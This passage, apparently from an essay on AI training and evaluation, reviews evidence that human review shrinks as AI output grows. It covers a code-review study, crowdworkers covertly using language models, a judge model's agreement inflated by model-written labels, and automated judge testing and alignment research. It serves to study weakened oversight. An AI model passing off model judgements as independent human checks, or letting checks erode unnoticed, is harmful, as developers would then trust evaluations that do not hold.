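Software companies have already had to decide what to do when models produce more work than people can check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026; not the team that timed chatbot annotators) studied a company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI tools. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

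By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and approved around half without comment in both periods. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so the amount of careful review each person did hardly changed.

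The company settled for less human checking rather than wait for its reviewers. The share of changes it accepted and the share it later reversed both stayed roughly level. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. They studied only one company, which didn't assign the tools at random.

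The comparison with training has limits. A company can test code before accepting it and reverse a bad change afterwards, but a developer can't simply remove the effects of bad labels from a model, because they are mixed with everything else it has learned. On the other hand, a developer can train on a sample, whereas every pull request needs a decision. The code review evidence is most useful for predicting how organisations behave. When checking holds up production, an organisation under pressure may check less and find no immediate sign of harm.

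### When human labels come from models

Language models may be doing some of the work still assigned to people. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. In a later study, about 30% of workers used one. Asking workers not to and making text harder to copy cut that share by about half. Both studies involved writing, which a chatbot makes much quicker. Choosing between two short replies takes less effort, so workers have less reason to use a chatbot, but their use of one would also be harder to detect.

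Having workers pass off a model's labels as their own matters most when the labels are used to check a model. Suppose a judge model agrees with careful people 80% of the time, but a third of the labels come from a model that always gives the same verdict as the judge. The measured agreement would be about 87%, and the developer would trust the judge more than it should. Collecting more labels from the same workers wouldn't solve this.

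Using models openly can work well. Cen and colleagues found that having trained people criticise a model's draft descriptions was faster and more accurate than having them edit the drafts by hand. The people did only what the model did unreliably, such as noticing that a camera it had described as still was moving.

### How much work is left?

There is a good case that little human work remains. In the earlier example, people would need 11,600 hours to make 100,000 comparisons of long answers. A developer who uses a model judge might instead need roughly 560 hours for 1,000 rubrics at 33 minutes each. At seven minutes per judgement, it would take roughly 300 hours for three people to judge each of 864 validation items, and 350 hours for an audit to show that serious mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The total is about a tenth of the original work.

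The saving depends on how varied the task is. If the answers covered ten subjects and each subject needed its own validation and audit, the human work would total about 7,000 hours, or 60% of the time needed to make all the comparisons by hand. The number of outputs has little effect on the human work, which could stay the same for a million comparisons as for 100,000. Making a million comparisons by hand would take 116,000 hours.

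Much of the work can also happen ahead of time. Physicians can write rubrics for medical questions before the model that will answer them exists, whereas on-policy human feedback has to wait for the model's outputs. Developers can run most of the validation on an older model's outputs, then do a smaller check on the new ones in case the judge grades them differently, as happened with the legal essays. This takes people out of the training loop, though it may not reduce their hours.

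Models are starting to do the checking too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that tests a model judge by generating items that ought to receive a particular score. A second model confirms that each item fits its intended score, and human review is optional. This finds weaknesses with little human effort, but the test contains only the kinds of mistake that a model generated. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels a study needs when model ratings supplement them. It accepts replacing people altogether where the task is well defined and errors matter little, but keeps experts as the standard for judgements about safety or mental health.

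Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment researchers goes further by having AI systems research how to make other AI systems behave as people intend. If such systems become good enough, they could design the rubrics, the judge and the tests themselves. People would then check research findings instead of labels, which takes more expertise but may involve far fewer items. Some findings would also be easy to test. If an automated researcher reported that its new judge was 95% accurate, a developer could confirm that to within 2 points with about 460 labels, provided it had people it trusted to supply them.
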